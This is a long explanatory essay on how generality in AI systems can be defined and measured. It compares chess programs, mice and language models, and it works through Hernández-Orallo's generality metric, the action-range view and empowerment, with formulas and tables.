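# Generality in AI systems: range of action, quality of prediction, or ability to learn

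## Narrow and general systems: the question and three test cases

In artificial intelligence, generality is the breadth of what a system covers. A narrow system covers few domains, however well it does in them, while a general system covers many. A domain is a set of situations, options and outcomes that a system deals with. Arbital's *Real-world domain*, an entry in an online reference work on advanced AI, lists face recognition, chess and driving as examples. Researchers have wanted general systems for almost as long as the field has existed. Allen Newell and his collaborators proposed a "General Problem Solver" in the late 1950s. Raji, Bender and colleagues recount in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that the project failed but helped to make general intelligence a goal of the field.

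Nobody has settled what kind of breadth makes an AI system general. According to Raji and colleagues, researchers often use "generality" to describe flexible systems that show competence on a wide range of tasks in a wide range of settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI capabilities and risks, similarly defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one function or domain. But it also counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to other tasks. The report therefore applies the same term on the basis of two different tests, what a system can do now and what somebody could adapt it to do.

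It is hard to say which is the most general of a chess program, a mouse and a language model. The chess program Stockfish is stronger than any human even on old hardware, according to its developers' notes for version 18, and they measured a further gain of up to 44 points on the Elo scale of playing strength for Stockfish 19. But it can only play chess. A mouse can find food and escape predators, but it cannot add two written numbers. A language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, can discuss almost any subject but has no body.

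Of the three systems, the language model can produce something useful on by far the most subjects, while the mouse can survive the most physical situations, since the other two have no bodies. Ranking them by what they could still learn is harder, because a mouse learns all its life, a language model mostly stops learning when its training ends, and the method behind one family of game programs has learned several games from scratch. Even the chess program's apparent last place depends on whether "the system" means the finished program or the method that produced it.

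Playing strength does not help decide whether a system is narrow or general, because it measures capability, meaning the difficulty of the tasks a system can do. It can rise for decades without the system becoming able to do any new kind of task. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that every system can be placed on a single scale. They argue that AI will probably combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman capacities in others.

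### Policies, world models, interfaces and real time

A policy is the rule by which a system turns what it has observed into an action, and an action is any output that changes the system's environment. Somebody who looks out of the window each morning and takes an umbrella if the sky is dark follows a policy. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g)$$

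Here $h_t$ is the history of everything the system has observed and done up to time $t$, and $g$ is the task. The policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each possible action, and the system samples its action $a_t$ from these probabilities. Including $g$ means one policy can be used for many tasks. A chess program doesn't need $g$ because its task never changes.

A world model is whatever inside a system lets it predict how its environment changes, including in response to the system's own actions. Predicting here means assigning probabilities to what comes next. A person who moves a glass away from the edge of a table before anyone knocks it off is relying on a world model. Researchers use the term loosely, as Zhu complains, to refer to a model of a robot's dynamics, a learned simulator or a video generator. Zhu's own definition covers any learned representation of an environment's structure,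 state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A world model doesn't have to capture everything; for example, a model of the atmosphere can be good enough for weather forecasting while leaving out most facts about the atmosphere.

An interface is the set of channels through which a system observes and acts. A friend on the telephone can hear and speak but cannot see or point. The friend gains both abilities by walking into the room, without learning anything new. The actions available to an AI system also depend partly on what others have connected it to. For example, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, evaluated language models on control tasks in a physics simulator through four interfaces. In one, the model chose low-level actions such as forces and torques at every step. This dependence on the interface matters when someone calls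 a language model narrow because it cannot pick up a cup.

A real-time environment keeps changing while the system decides, so a late action fails. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses the everyday example of running for a bus to illustrate how people learn to balance thinking against acting. It contrasts real-time environments with synchronous ones, which stay as they are until the agent acts. In the paper's formal version, a real-time environment moves to its next state after a fixed interval, applying the agent's action if one is ready and an empty action if not. If the interval is long enough, the two kinds of environment become the same, so time pressure is a matter of degree. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) had already described the problem in much the same way, with hazards and opportunities arising while the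 agent is still reasoning.

Chess with a clock falls between untimed chess and driving. A player who takes too long loses, but the position doesn't change while the player thinks, so the player's calculations stay valid. A driver's calculations can become outdated before they are finished, for example if a deer steps onto the road.

### How each system works

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind built, is a convenient example of a game-playing system because its design is simple and well documented. It consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a position $s$ and computes

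$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities for the possible moves and $v$ is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the outcome, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) likens $\mathbf{p}$ to a first glance at the board. The search then runs simulated continuations of the game. The probabilities in $\mathbf{p}$ set the order in which it examines moves, the network scores the positions that come up, and the estimate for each move improves as the simulations accumulate. At the end AlphaZero plays the move that the simulations visited most.

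*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that the network starts with random parameters and the system trains it by playing against itself. Search makes each new game slightly better than the games already stored. Training repeatedly adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the moves played and the final results, while newer games replace older ones. AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules of the game, which determine the position that follows each move, so the system in effect has a perfect world model of a very small world.

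This method is more general than the programs it produces. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook the then-current version of Stockfish at chess after four hours of training, the program Elmo at shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) in under two, and an earlier DeepMind program at Go after eight. But the researchers trained a separate instance for each game, and the one trained on chess could not play Go.

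Stockfish chooses its moves somewhat differently. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that a network assigns a value to each position, and an older technique, alpha-beta search, uses those values to find the best move. Alpha-beta search saves work by dropping a line of play once that line proves no better than an alternative already found. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish searches over 500 million positions a second. It still combines an evaluation of positions with a search through possible futures, all of which consist of legal chess moves.

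A mouse senses and acts continuously rather than in turns. Smells, sounds, light and the touch of its whiskers reach it all the time, and its muscles are always working, even if only to hold it still. It has to choose a direction while the cat is already moving. According to predictive processing, an influential theory of the brain, the animal constantly predicts what it will sense next, and the errors in those predictions both correct the movement in progress and alter later predictions. It is still unclear how much of an animal's behaviour the theory explains, but sensing, moving and learning certainly overlap in time. A mouse that finds grain behind a cupboard can go back there the next night without being retrained.

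The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers build a language model. In pre-training, they train a network on an enormous amount of text, often with images and audio, for weeks or months using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For text, the network learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about what people write and, through that, about the subjects they cover. Developers then shape how the model uses this knowledge by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. These rewards and penalties are based on human feedback or, in fields such as mathematics and coding, on a program's check of the answer. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

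The last stage adds tools. Software around the model, called scaffolding, gives it memory, a web browser or control of a computer, and together they can pursue a goal over many steps. The report therefore separates models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that puts several models behind a chat window with web access and filters. The distinction matters when calling either one general, because a model alone can only produce text, images or sound, while a system with a browser can buy a train ticket.

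*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (artificial general intelligence) states that a model never learns again after developers train and deploy it, whereas humans learn all the time. This is a little too strong as a description of practice, because developers often keep fine-tuning models after release and connect them to databases of recent facts. But developers decide when these updates happen, while a mouse learns without anyone updating it.

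Whether it is correct to say that a language model has no body also depends on when the claim is made. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that AI systems could not yet integrate with robotic components to do basic physical tasks such as housework. *Robot-Use Agents*, which covers newer models, describes language models that operate a robot as a tool, as they already do a calculator. Researchers had long objected that such models respond too slowly and lack spatial and physical understanding. According to the paper, those limits are "starting to melt away", though the debate continues.

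### Three candidate answers

People who disagree about which of these systems is most general tend to define generality in one of three ways.

- Range of actions: a system is more general the greater the variety of outcomes it can bring about through its actions, in the world and in real time.
- Quality of prediction: a system is more general the more of the world it models and predicts well.
- Ability to learn: a system is more general the more readily it learns new skills across many domains.

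*General intelligence*, another Arbital entry, gives an example that helps distinguish the three answers. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, could not have telephoned him in the middle of the night to make him play badly the next day, though doing so could in principle have improved its chances. Its only outputs were legal Go moves, it had no model of telephones or human sleep, and it had no means of learning about either. AlphaGo is narrow on all three answers, so hardly anyone disputes that classification.

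A language model may do well on one of the three measures, action, prediction and learning, and poorly on another. Its training text includes a good deal about sleep and telephones, so it can predict how the call would affect the champion. It can place the call only if somebody has given it a telephone line. Whether it could master an unfamiliar telephone system by trial and error, and still have the skill a week later, is a separate question. A mouse has no model of telephones, but it acts, predicts and learns within its own surroundings without anyone connecting it to anything.

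A system's range of action is distinct from both the realism of its domain and its competence. Arbital separates realistic domains from what it calls the real-world domain, which contains all of reality. A self-driving car works in real time with imperfect sensors, but it can only steer, accelerate and brake. If it ran a hedge fund and hired a human driver with the profits, it would be acting in the real-world domain, where it could use any option that worked. A wide range of actions also does not guarantee competence, which is reliable success in reaching goals by acting. A robot that moves its joints at random has many possible actions but achieves almost nothing.

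Measuring generality by the ability to learn excludes what an animal can do from birth. In the Arbital entry's example, bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human looks at both and imagines a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. A creature with a hundred inborn skills could score very high on range of actions and low on ability to learn.

### Why forecasters care

When general AI will arrive depends on what counts as general AI, and the three answers can give different dates for the same machines. If discussing almost any subject is enough, general AI is already here. The computer scientist Yann LeCun uses a different standard. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* reports him saying that "we can't even reproduce cat intelligence or rat intelligence", since any house cat can plan very complex actions. Someone who accepts his standard can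 agree about every test score with someone who thinks general AI is here, and still hold that it has not arrived.

*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), on the book website If Anyone Builds It, says the answer to its title question could be yes or no, depending on what the questioner means, whereas Deep Blue, the chess computer of the 1990s, was plainly narrow. Its guess in August 2025 was that GPT-5 reasoned less generally than a human child because its patterns were shallower, though it had vastly more of them to compensate. It does not claim to know what would close the gap, which might take a little more scale, one new algorithm, or four more breakthroughs.

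That last uncertainty would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* treats it as the question that forecasts depend on. If large language models (LLMs) can already reason in a general way, further scaling might be enough to reach general AI soon. If they cannot, forecasters have to allow time for discoveries whose timing nobody can predict. Theory does not settle the question. The network design behind language models is capable of general reasoning in principle when the model can write out its steps, but training on text prediction may not produce such reasoning. Flat denials have also been unreliable, because people have repeatedly announced that language models can never do some particular thing, only for the next version to do it.

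## Separating generality from intelligence

People often treat intelligence and generality as one quantity, for example when they rank systems from narrow AI up to human-level AI and beyond. An alternative is to treat them as two axes. Intelligence is then how well a system does within its domains, which is close to capability, and generality is how much those domains cover. The strong version of this idea is that the axes are orthogonal, so any combination is possible and knowing a system's position on one axis doesn't help predict its position on the other. The term comes from the orthogonality thesis, an older claim in AI safety that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which doesn't address the difference between narrow and general systems.

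AlphaGo is the standard example of high intelligence with low generality. DeepMind's earlier, weaker versions of it were less intelligent but no narrower. Insects are supposed to combine low intelligence with high generality. They find food, mates and shelter in a changing physical world, yet male jewel beetles have tried to mate with beer bottles, apparently mistaking them for females. On this view, someone with a PhD is more intelligent than a child but not more general, since both talk, handle objects and deal with other people.

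By the same reasoning, humans are much more intelligent than chimpanzees but hardly more general. Arbital's *General intelligence* disagrees, saying that humans can learn a far wider variety of domains than chimpanzees can. It accepts that no intelligence is perfectly general. Humans can work out how to launch a space probe, but they cannot reverse a strong cryptographic hash, a scrambled code designed to be impossible to undo. But it rejects as a fallacy the conclusion that, because of such limits, the human lead over chimpanzees is nothing special.

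I think the PhD example is less straightforward than it looks, because the adult can solve a differential equation, interpret a contract and drive a car, and the child can do none of these. If generality were a count of tasks, the adult would be more general. To avoid that conclusion, one has to count the adult's extra tasks as harder versions of things the child already does, such as reasoning about quantities or moving around. It is less clear that reading a contract is a harder version of anything a chimpanzee does. The two-axis view therefore needs a rule for deciding whether a new task is a new kind of task or a harder version of an old one.

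### Objections to independence

One objection to treating generality and intelligence as separate axes is that some combinations are impossible. If the horizontal axis is the number of tasks a system can do and the vertical axis is how well it does them, no system can be far to the right and at zero on the vertical axis, because a system that fails at every task can't do any of them. Defenders of the two-axis view can concede this and still hold that the axes are largely independent elsewhere. The older orthogonality thesis has similar exceptions. Animals, for example, aren't intelligent enough to grasp the goal of spreading their genes, so they instead pursue things that tend to have that result, such as sex.

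This reply seems right to me, but it makes generality depend on how well a system must perform a task to count as covering it. An insect covers many tasks if any success above zero is enough, but almost none outside its own specialities if it must match a competent adult human.

A chicken seems to be a general creature of low intelligence, but it would do worse than chance at a Rubik's cube. A robot arm that turns the faces at random will eventually solve the cube, although at one turn a second this could easily take longer than the universe has existed. A chicken is unlikely to turn the faces at all. If most tasks are like this, chickens fail at most tasks and are not general at all.

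However, the comparison partly reflects a difference in interfaces. The arm's designers built it so that every movement it makes is a legal turn, while the chicken has no fingers. The arm would also do worse than the chicken at finding food or a safe place to sleep. One could call the chicken general by restricting the list to tasks that animals usually face, but its generality would then be relative to that list, since it would be narrow on a list of puzzles.

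The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has suggested that what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence" is a product:

$$\text{Intelligence}_2 = \text{Generality} \times \text{Intelligence}_1$$

Here $\text{Intelligence}_1$ is skill within a system's domains and $\text{Intelligence}_2$ is the everyday notion. The formula explains why people hesitate to call a chess program intelligent even when nobody can beat it. It also makes everyday intelligence depend on generality, which is one of its factors. But $\text{Intelligence}_1$ could still be independent of generality, so the two-axis claim could still hold for skill within domains. The product also loses information. If generality and skill could be measured in units, a system with generality 2 and skill 8 would score the same as one with generality 8 and skill 2.

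The objection I find most serious is that some levels of generality may require a certain amount of intelligence. Humans accumulate knowledge across generations through language, which probably takes a good deal of intelligence. If the resulting culture opened up domains that no other animal deals with, then greater intelligence made humans more general. Someone can accept this and still treat generality and intelligence as separate axes, but they would have to give up the claim that humans are hardly more general than chimpanzees.

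Ordinary experience with people also suggests that intelligence and generality are correlated. Some people are exceptional at music and poor at everything else, but people who are good in one area tend to be good in several. Measuring how closely intelligence and generality are correlated requires a number for each.

### The 2021 generality metric

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposed such numbers. Psychologists already had the *g* factor, which accounts statistically for the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. But *g* describes a population, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular person, animal or program is general.

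Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose using difficulty to measure an individual's generality. They define a fully general agent as one that solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty. They reject the more obvious measure, how evenly an agent scores across tasks, because it depends on how the questions are grouped. In their example, two agents attempt six tasks of four questions each, and both get 62.5% of the questions right. Agent *a* scores something on every task, while agent *b* fails two tasks completely, so *a* looks more general. But when the same 24 questions are sorted into four subject areas, *a* fails every question in one area. When they are sorted by difficulty, *b* reliably solves the easy questions and drops off sharply on harder ones, while *a* is unreliable at every level.

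The calculation starts from the agent characteristic curve, $\psi(h)$, which is the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that the agent gets right. Capability is the area under this curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

The next quantity is the average difficulty of the tasks that the agent solves:

$$\mathbb{H} = \frac{1}{\Psi}\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

For an agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, $\mathbb{H}$ is exactly half of $\Psi$. Spread measures how far an agent departs from that pattern, and generality $\Gamma$ is its reciprocal:

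$$S = \sqrt{(2\mathbb{H} - \Psi)\,\Psi}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

Suppose difficulties run from 0 to 10. An agent that solves half of the tasks at every difficulty has a curve with height 0.5 and length 10, so its capability is 5. The average difficulty of its successes is also 5, and its spread is $\sqrt{(10-5)\times 5} = 5$. An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it has the same capability, but its successes have an average difficulty of 2.5. Its spread is $\sqrt{(5-5)\times 5} = 0$, which makes its generality infinite.

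| What the agent solves | Capability | Average difficulty solved | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing beyond | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| 80% up to 5, 20% beyond | 5 | 3.5 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Half at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything beyond | 5 | 7.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

The last column rescales spread so that tests with different difficulty scales can be compared. It gives 1 to a perfect step, 0 to an agent whose success doesn't depend on difficulty, and −1 to an agent that solves only the hardest tasks. (The published formula takes the square root of a quantity that is negative for most agents, so I have assumed that the root keeps the sign, which gives the range from −1 to 1 that the paper describes.)

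An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond also has a spread of 0. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) made this point about an earlier version of the metric, under which an agent that is perfect up to difficulty 2 is as general as one that is perfect up to difficulty 5, but less capable. This formalizes the comparison between the child and the PhD. Maximally general agents are also easy to predict, because one that solves a task will solve every easier task.

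Evolution or an engineer might produce agents of this kind because resources are limited. If tasks are equally likely and equally rewarded, and harder ones use more resources, an agent succeeds most often by covering the easy ones. For example, an animal that can handle two easy situations will tend to do better than one that can handle only a single hard one. This conclusion depends on the equal rewards, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that real environments often reward specialists.

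### Does the metric measure breadth?

The metric matches the two axes only imperfectly. Suppose there are ten domains, each with tasks spread evenly from difficulty 0 to 10. A specialist that solves everything in one domain and nothing elsewhere has a flat curve at 0.1 and a capability of 1. An agent that does only the easiest tenth of the tasks in every domain also has a capability of 1. Most people would call the specialist more intelligent within its domain, but the area under the curve multiplies its skill by the small share of tasks it covers. Capability is therefore closer to Barnett's product than to $\text{Intelligence}_1$.

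Even more oddly, two agents can get the same generality when one covers nine times as much as the other. A flat curve of height $c$ that ends at difficulty $q$ has a spread of $q\sqrt{c(1-c)}$. With $q = 10$, an agent that has mastered one domain in ten ($c = 0.1$) has a spread of 3, and so does an agent that has mastered nine in ten ($c = 0.9$). Normalising can separate them, but only if the test includes tasks that are too hard for both. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 20, the first agent scores about 0.73 and the second about 0.95. On a scale from 0 to 10, both score 0.

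The metric therefore measures how closely an agent's successes follow the order of difficulty. This is related to breadth, because a specialist will fail easy tasks outside its speciality, but it is a different thing. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) contains a measure that tracks breadth more directly:

$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu,\delta}(A;B) = \sup\{\theta : P_{\tau\sim\mu}(\Pi(\tau,A;B) \geq \theta) \geq 1-\delta\}$$

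In this formula, $\Pi$ is the performance of agent $A$ on task $\tau$ with resource budget $B$, and $\mu$ is the distribution of tasks. The formula gives the highest score that the agent reaches on at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the tasks. If $\delta$ is 0.2, the agent that has mastered nine of the ten domains scores 1 and the specialist scores 0. The disadvantage is that an agent that does something simple in every domain but fails most tasks also scores 0.

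In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose evaluating language models by generality and dropping intelligence altogether. They compare three engineers who each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first tries to raise the robot's average performance across all three games. The second concentrates on handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" but cannot find one that fits such different games. The example shows that an engineer can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden trait, but it doesn't rule out such a trait, because the third engineer's failure is assumed.

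Their mathematics is less convincing. They first define generality as average performance, and then argue that averages are inadequate because one agent may fail only trivial tasks while another fails only the hardest. To capture that difference they adopt the characteristic curve and the reciprocal of spread, but they redefine spread as the dispersion of an agent's successes around their own average difficulty:

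$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h-\bar{h})^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

On this definition, the agent that solves everything up to 5 has a spread of about 3.2 rather than 0. The agent that solves only tasks between 5 and 10 has the same spread, because its successes also fill a band of width 5. The new formula therefore gives equal generality to two agents of the kind Dhar and colleagues wanted to tell apart.

### Results for people, animals and programs

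Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested whether their measures of capability and generality vary separately in practice. In their largest study of individual people, 496 participants attempted 23 mazes, trying to find a route through each that collected as many yellow dots as possible. A maze's difficulty depended on features such as its size and the density of its dots. The correlation between capability and normalised generality was 0.03, so how well people did was almost unrelated to how consistently they solved the easier mazes. Average normalised generality was 0.31, and about 13% of participants did worse on easy mazes than on hard ones. The paper suggests that some of them relied on a special strategy, such as staying near the middle, that works only for certain mazes.

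This is the paper's best evidence that the axes are separate, but it comes from a single kind of puzzle. A person counts as "general" here if they perform consistently across mazes, whether or not they can do other things, such as cook or learn a language.

The letter series test compared 48 people with 12 programs. In each of its 35 problems, the test taker had to supply a letter that continues a series or fills a gap in it. A formula set each problem's difficulty by combining the length of the shortest program able to generate the series with the time that program takes to run. Among the people, the correlation between capability and normalised generality was 0.36, so more capable people tended to be somewhat more general. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions performed very well but were less general than most of the people. They solved difficult series that followed such progressions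 but failed simple ones that followed other patterns. Their profile is the closest in the data to AlphaGo's, although the test covers only letter series.

For object recognition, the paper reanalysed an earlier experiment with 1,472 people, five macaques and six neural network designs. The people and monkeys saw a distorted image for a tenth of a second, then chose which of two clear images showed the same object, such as a zebra or a dromedary. The amount and type of distortion set the difficulty. Humans scored highest on both capability and generality, and the correlation between the two was 0.92. That correlation is weak evidence because it compares only eight groups, the range of difficulties was small, and the paper warns that the set-up may have produced it. Humans and macaques always scored above 60% on the easiest images, while none of the networks did.

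The last of these experiments used data on how well 10 rats remembered smells. On each trial a rat had to tell a new odour from one it had already smelled, and the number of odours to remember grew to about 70. Most of the rats had nearly flat curves, with accuracy declining only slightly as the number grew, so their measured generality was low. Researchers had assumed that a rat would do well up to the limit of its memory and then fail.

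I doubt that this makes the rats narrow. If accuracy hardly depends on the number of odours, a simpler explanation is that this number is a poor measure of a trial's difficulty. Low generality can result from an uneven agent or from a bad difficulty scale, and we cannot tell which from the formula alone.

The results support a modest version of the two-axis claim. The two numbers can diverge, and programs that rely on narrow tricks can be capable without being general. But correlations ranging from 0.03 to 0.92 don't support full independence, and each test covers only one type of task.

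### The choice of tasks and difficulty scale

The choice of difficulty scale can also change which system counts as most general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used different scales to compare the same 419 programs on the same task, sorting iris flowers into three species from four measurements. When difficulty depended on how many of a flower's closest neighbours in the data belonged to another species, the most general program was a kind of decision tree. When it depended on how many conditions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the most general program was a support vector machine.

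Finding a difficulty scale that covers several domains is harder still. Someone would have to decide which chess problem is as hard as crossing a busy road, and the answer differs for a mouse and a computer. One option is to call a task hard if most agents fail it, but then an individual's generality depends on who else took the test, which the metric was supposed to avoid. Another is to measure difficulty by the resources a task requires. The paper raises the possibility of a universal measure of difficulty but leaves it to future work.

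The list of tasks needs a justification too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no non-arbitrary way to divide up and weight all possible goals and environments, so any model that assigns a system a precise level of general intelligence will have an equally plausible rival that assigns it a very different one. They point out that humans can achieve their goals in only a small part of the universe, and would fail almost everywhere in the deep sea or interstellar space. Two numbers preserve more information than one, but the objection applies to both. *The Relativity of AGI* responds by making the distribution of tasks and the budget of resources part of any claim that a system is general. On this approach, describing a system as "general" is incomplete unless both are specified.

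Even a complete description of this kind doesn't specify what the tasks should be. The characteristic curve needs only a score at each level of difficulty, whether for predicting the next letter of a series or for finding food in a forest. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also suggest applying it to learning, with difficulty depending on how much exploration and training an agent gets and which earlier skills it needs. A system could have a steep curve for predictions and an irregular one for actions, and the metric gives no basis for choosing either as the measure of its generality.

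## Measuring generality by the range of actions

Anyone who measures generality by the range of actions can make a short case that a mouse is more general than a language model:

1. A system is narrow if its domain is small and general if its domain is large.
2. The largest domain is the physical world, where anything that works is an option.
3. Animals sense and act in the physical world in real time.
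4. A language model acts only through text, which is abstract and doesn't run in real time.
5. Animals are therefore more general than language models.

The argument is appealing partly because it distinguishes explaining how to do something from doing it. A language model can explain how to get out of a flooding basement but can't get out of one itself, as a mouse can.

### The physical world as a domain

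Nearly everyone would agree that a larger domain makes a system more general, but it is less clear what it takes to have the physical world as a domain. If sensing and acting on the world in real time were enough, a thermostat would be as general as a mouse, since it senses the temperature of a room and switches on a heater.

In Arbital's sense, whether a system's domain is the real world depends on the options it can use, not on where it is. A chess player, for example, could try to win by making funny faces to distract the opponent.

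This stricter reading excludes the thermostat, but it also makes it doubtful that the mouse qualifies. A mouse that smells grain behind a cupboard can climb, squeeze or gnaw its way in, but it can't persuade anyone to move the cupboard. The argument therefore uses "the physical world" in two senses. Animals certainly act there in the sense that also applies to thermostats, but only partly in the sense that makes it the largest domain. A defender can repair the argument by claiming only that animals have a great many options, but would then have to compare the number of options with a language model's.

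Arbital describes artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn new domains, and predicts that this ability will lead to using many kinds of real-world options. On this view, a wide range of actions is a result of generality rather than what generality consists of.

Acting in real time doesn't make a domain larger either, as the self-driving car shows. But slowness prevents a system from bringing about some outcomes. A system that needs ten seconds to decide can't catch a falling cup, though it can still draft a contract. Speed is therefore best treated as one factor that determines which outcomes a system can bring about. Experiments under time limits could show how many outcomes language models lose by being slow.

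### Text as an interface

The premise about text is the weakest in the argument, because a small set of basic outputs can combine into an enormous variety of results. A person's only direct outputs are muscle contractions, and nobody concludes that people have few options. Computing is the extreme case. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) recall Alonzo Church and Alan Turing's argument that elementary operations can be combined to compute anything computable.

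Text has a similar reach if a person or machine acts on it. A language model can write a program for a computer to run, a command that opens a greenhouse vent, or a message asking a neighbour to close the vent by hand. It can also direct a robot if it has access to one.

But a mouse's teeth work on anything soft enough, while the command works only if an engineer has connected the vent, and the message works only if the neighbour agrees. In a forest with no computers or people, the model could do almost nothing. A defender of the argument could say that the mouse's actions are its own, while the model's depend on others. However, most of what people bring about also depends on others, and needing a hospital doesn't make a surgeon's abilities narrow.

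Some people also call language models narrow because developers train them to do one thing, predict words. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) considers this misleading, because predicting text well requires many capabilities. His point shows that a single kind of output is poor evidence of a small domain. It doesn't show that the model can take many actions, because it concerns what the model has learned.

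The mouse's range of action barely overlaps with the language model's. A mouse can hide from an owl, and a model with a browser can fill in a tax return. Since neither range contains the other, ranking them requires some way to count the actions in each.

### What to count

El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare several measures of the generality of software and find that they produce different rankings. The European Union's AI Act associates generality with the variety of a system's purposes, but those purposes can be described broadly or narrowly. If a language model translates messages on a social media platform, its purpose could be social media, translation, or just predicting the next token. The model has a single purpose under the narrow description, next-token prediction. It looks very general under the broad one, but a basic encryption algorithm would look even more general.

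Another approach is to weight uses by how much money they make. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, a leaked document shows that OpenAI and Microsoft privately regarded a system as general if it generated hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. By that standard, Google's advertising algorithms should count as more general than language models, since Google earned about $238 billion from advertising in 2023.

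El-Mhamdi and colleagues lean towards counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. They accept that this measure makes a model with trillions of parameters specialised if users can request only the next token. A developer could also make one model look ten times as general by offering translation, summarising and eight other services under separate names. The measure would also give a mouse a score of zero, because a mouse doesn't take requests from users.

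The action view requires counting the results a system can bring about, whether or not anyone asks or pays for them. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) explains that counting movements is not enough, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results. For example, turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result if only the visible page matters, but different results if the feeling of the hand moving is included.

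Klyubin and colleagues define what an agent does entirely by what it perceives. Suppose a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any effect of the firing, directly or indirectly, the ability to cause it doesn't count as control.

### Empowerment

The resulting measure is called empowerment, and it is the maximum information that an agent's next $n$ actions can carry about its later observations:

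$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\, S_{t+n})$$

Here $A^n$ is the sequence of $n$ actions that starts at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent's sensors register $n$ steps later. $I$ is the mutual information between them, the average number of bits of information that the later observation gives about which actions the agent took. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. $p(a^n)$ is the probability of each possible sequence of actions, and the formula uses the probabilities that make $I$ largest.

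Empowerment measures how much an agent controls what it observes, rather than how varied its observations are. Suppose an agent has two buttons, one that turns a lamp on and one that turns it off. The agent can tell from the lamp which button it pressed, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If the lamp instead flickers at random whatever the agent presses, the agent sees just as much variety but its empowerment is 0. A later paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), describes empowerment as quantifying "the options available and visible to the organism".

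Empowerment is simple to calculate when every action has one certain outcome. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that it is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Consider an agent on an open square grid that can move north, south, east or west or stay put, and that always senses which cell it is in. After one step it can be in any of 5 cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. The 25 possible sequences of two actions lead to only 13 cells, because going north then east ends in the same place as going east then north. Its two-step empowerment is therefore $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits. In a walled corner the same agent can reach fewer cells, so its empowerment is lower.

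| Steps ahead | Action sequences | Cells reachable on the open grid | Empowerment (bits) | Cells reachable from a corner | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 125 | 25 | 4.64 | 10 | 3.32 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 | 21 | 4.39 |

Salge and colleagues did not design empowerment for a particular task or body, and they suggest that it could in principle be used to compare different organisms. It also fits some ordinary preferences, such as wanting to be free rather than imprisoned, or wanting to own a corkscrew even when there is no bottle to open. Empowerment seems to provide the single unit that the action view needs to compare mice, chess programs and language models.

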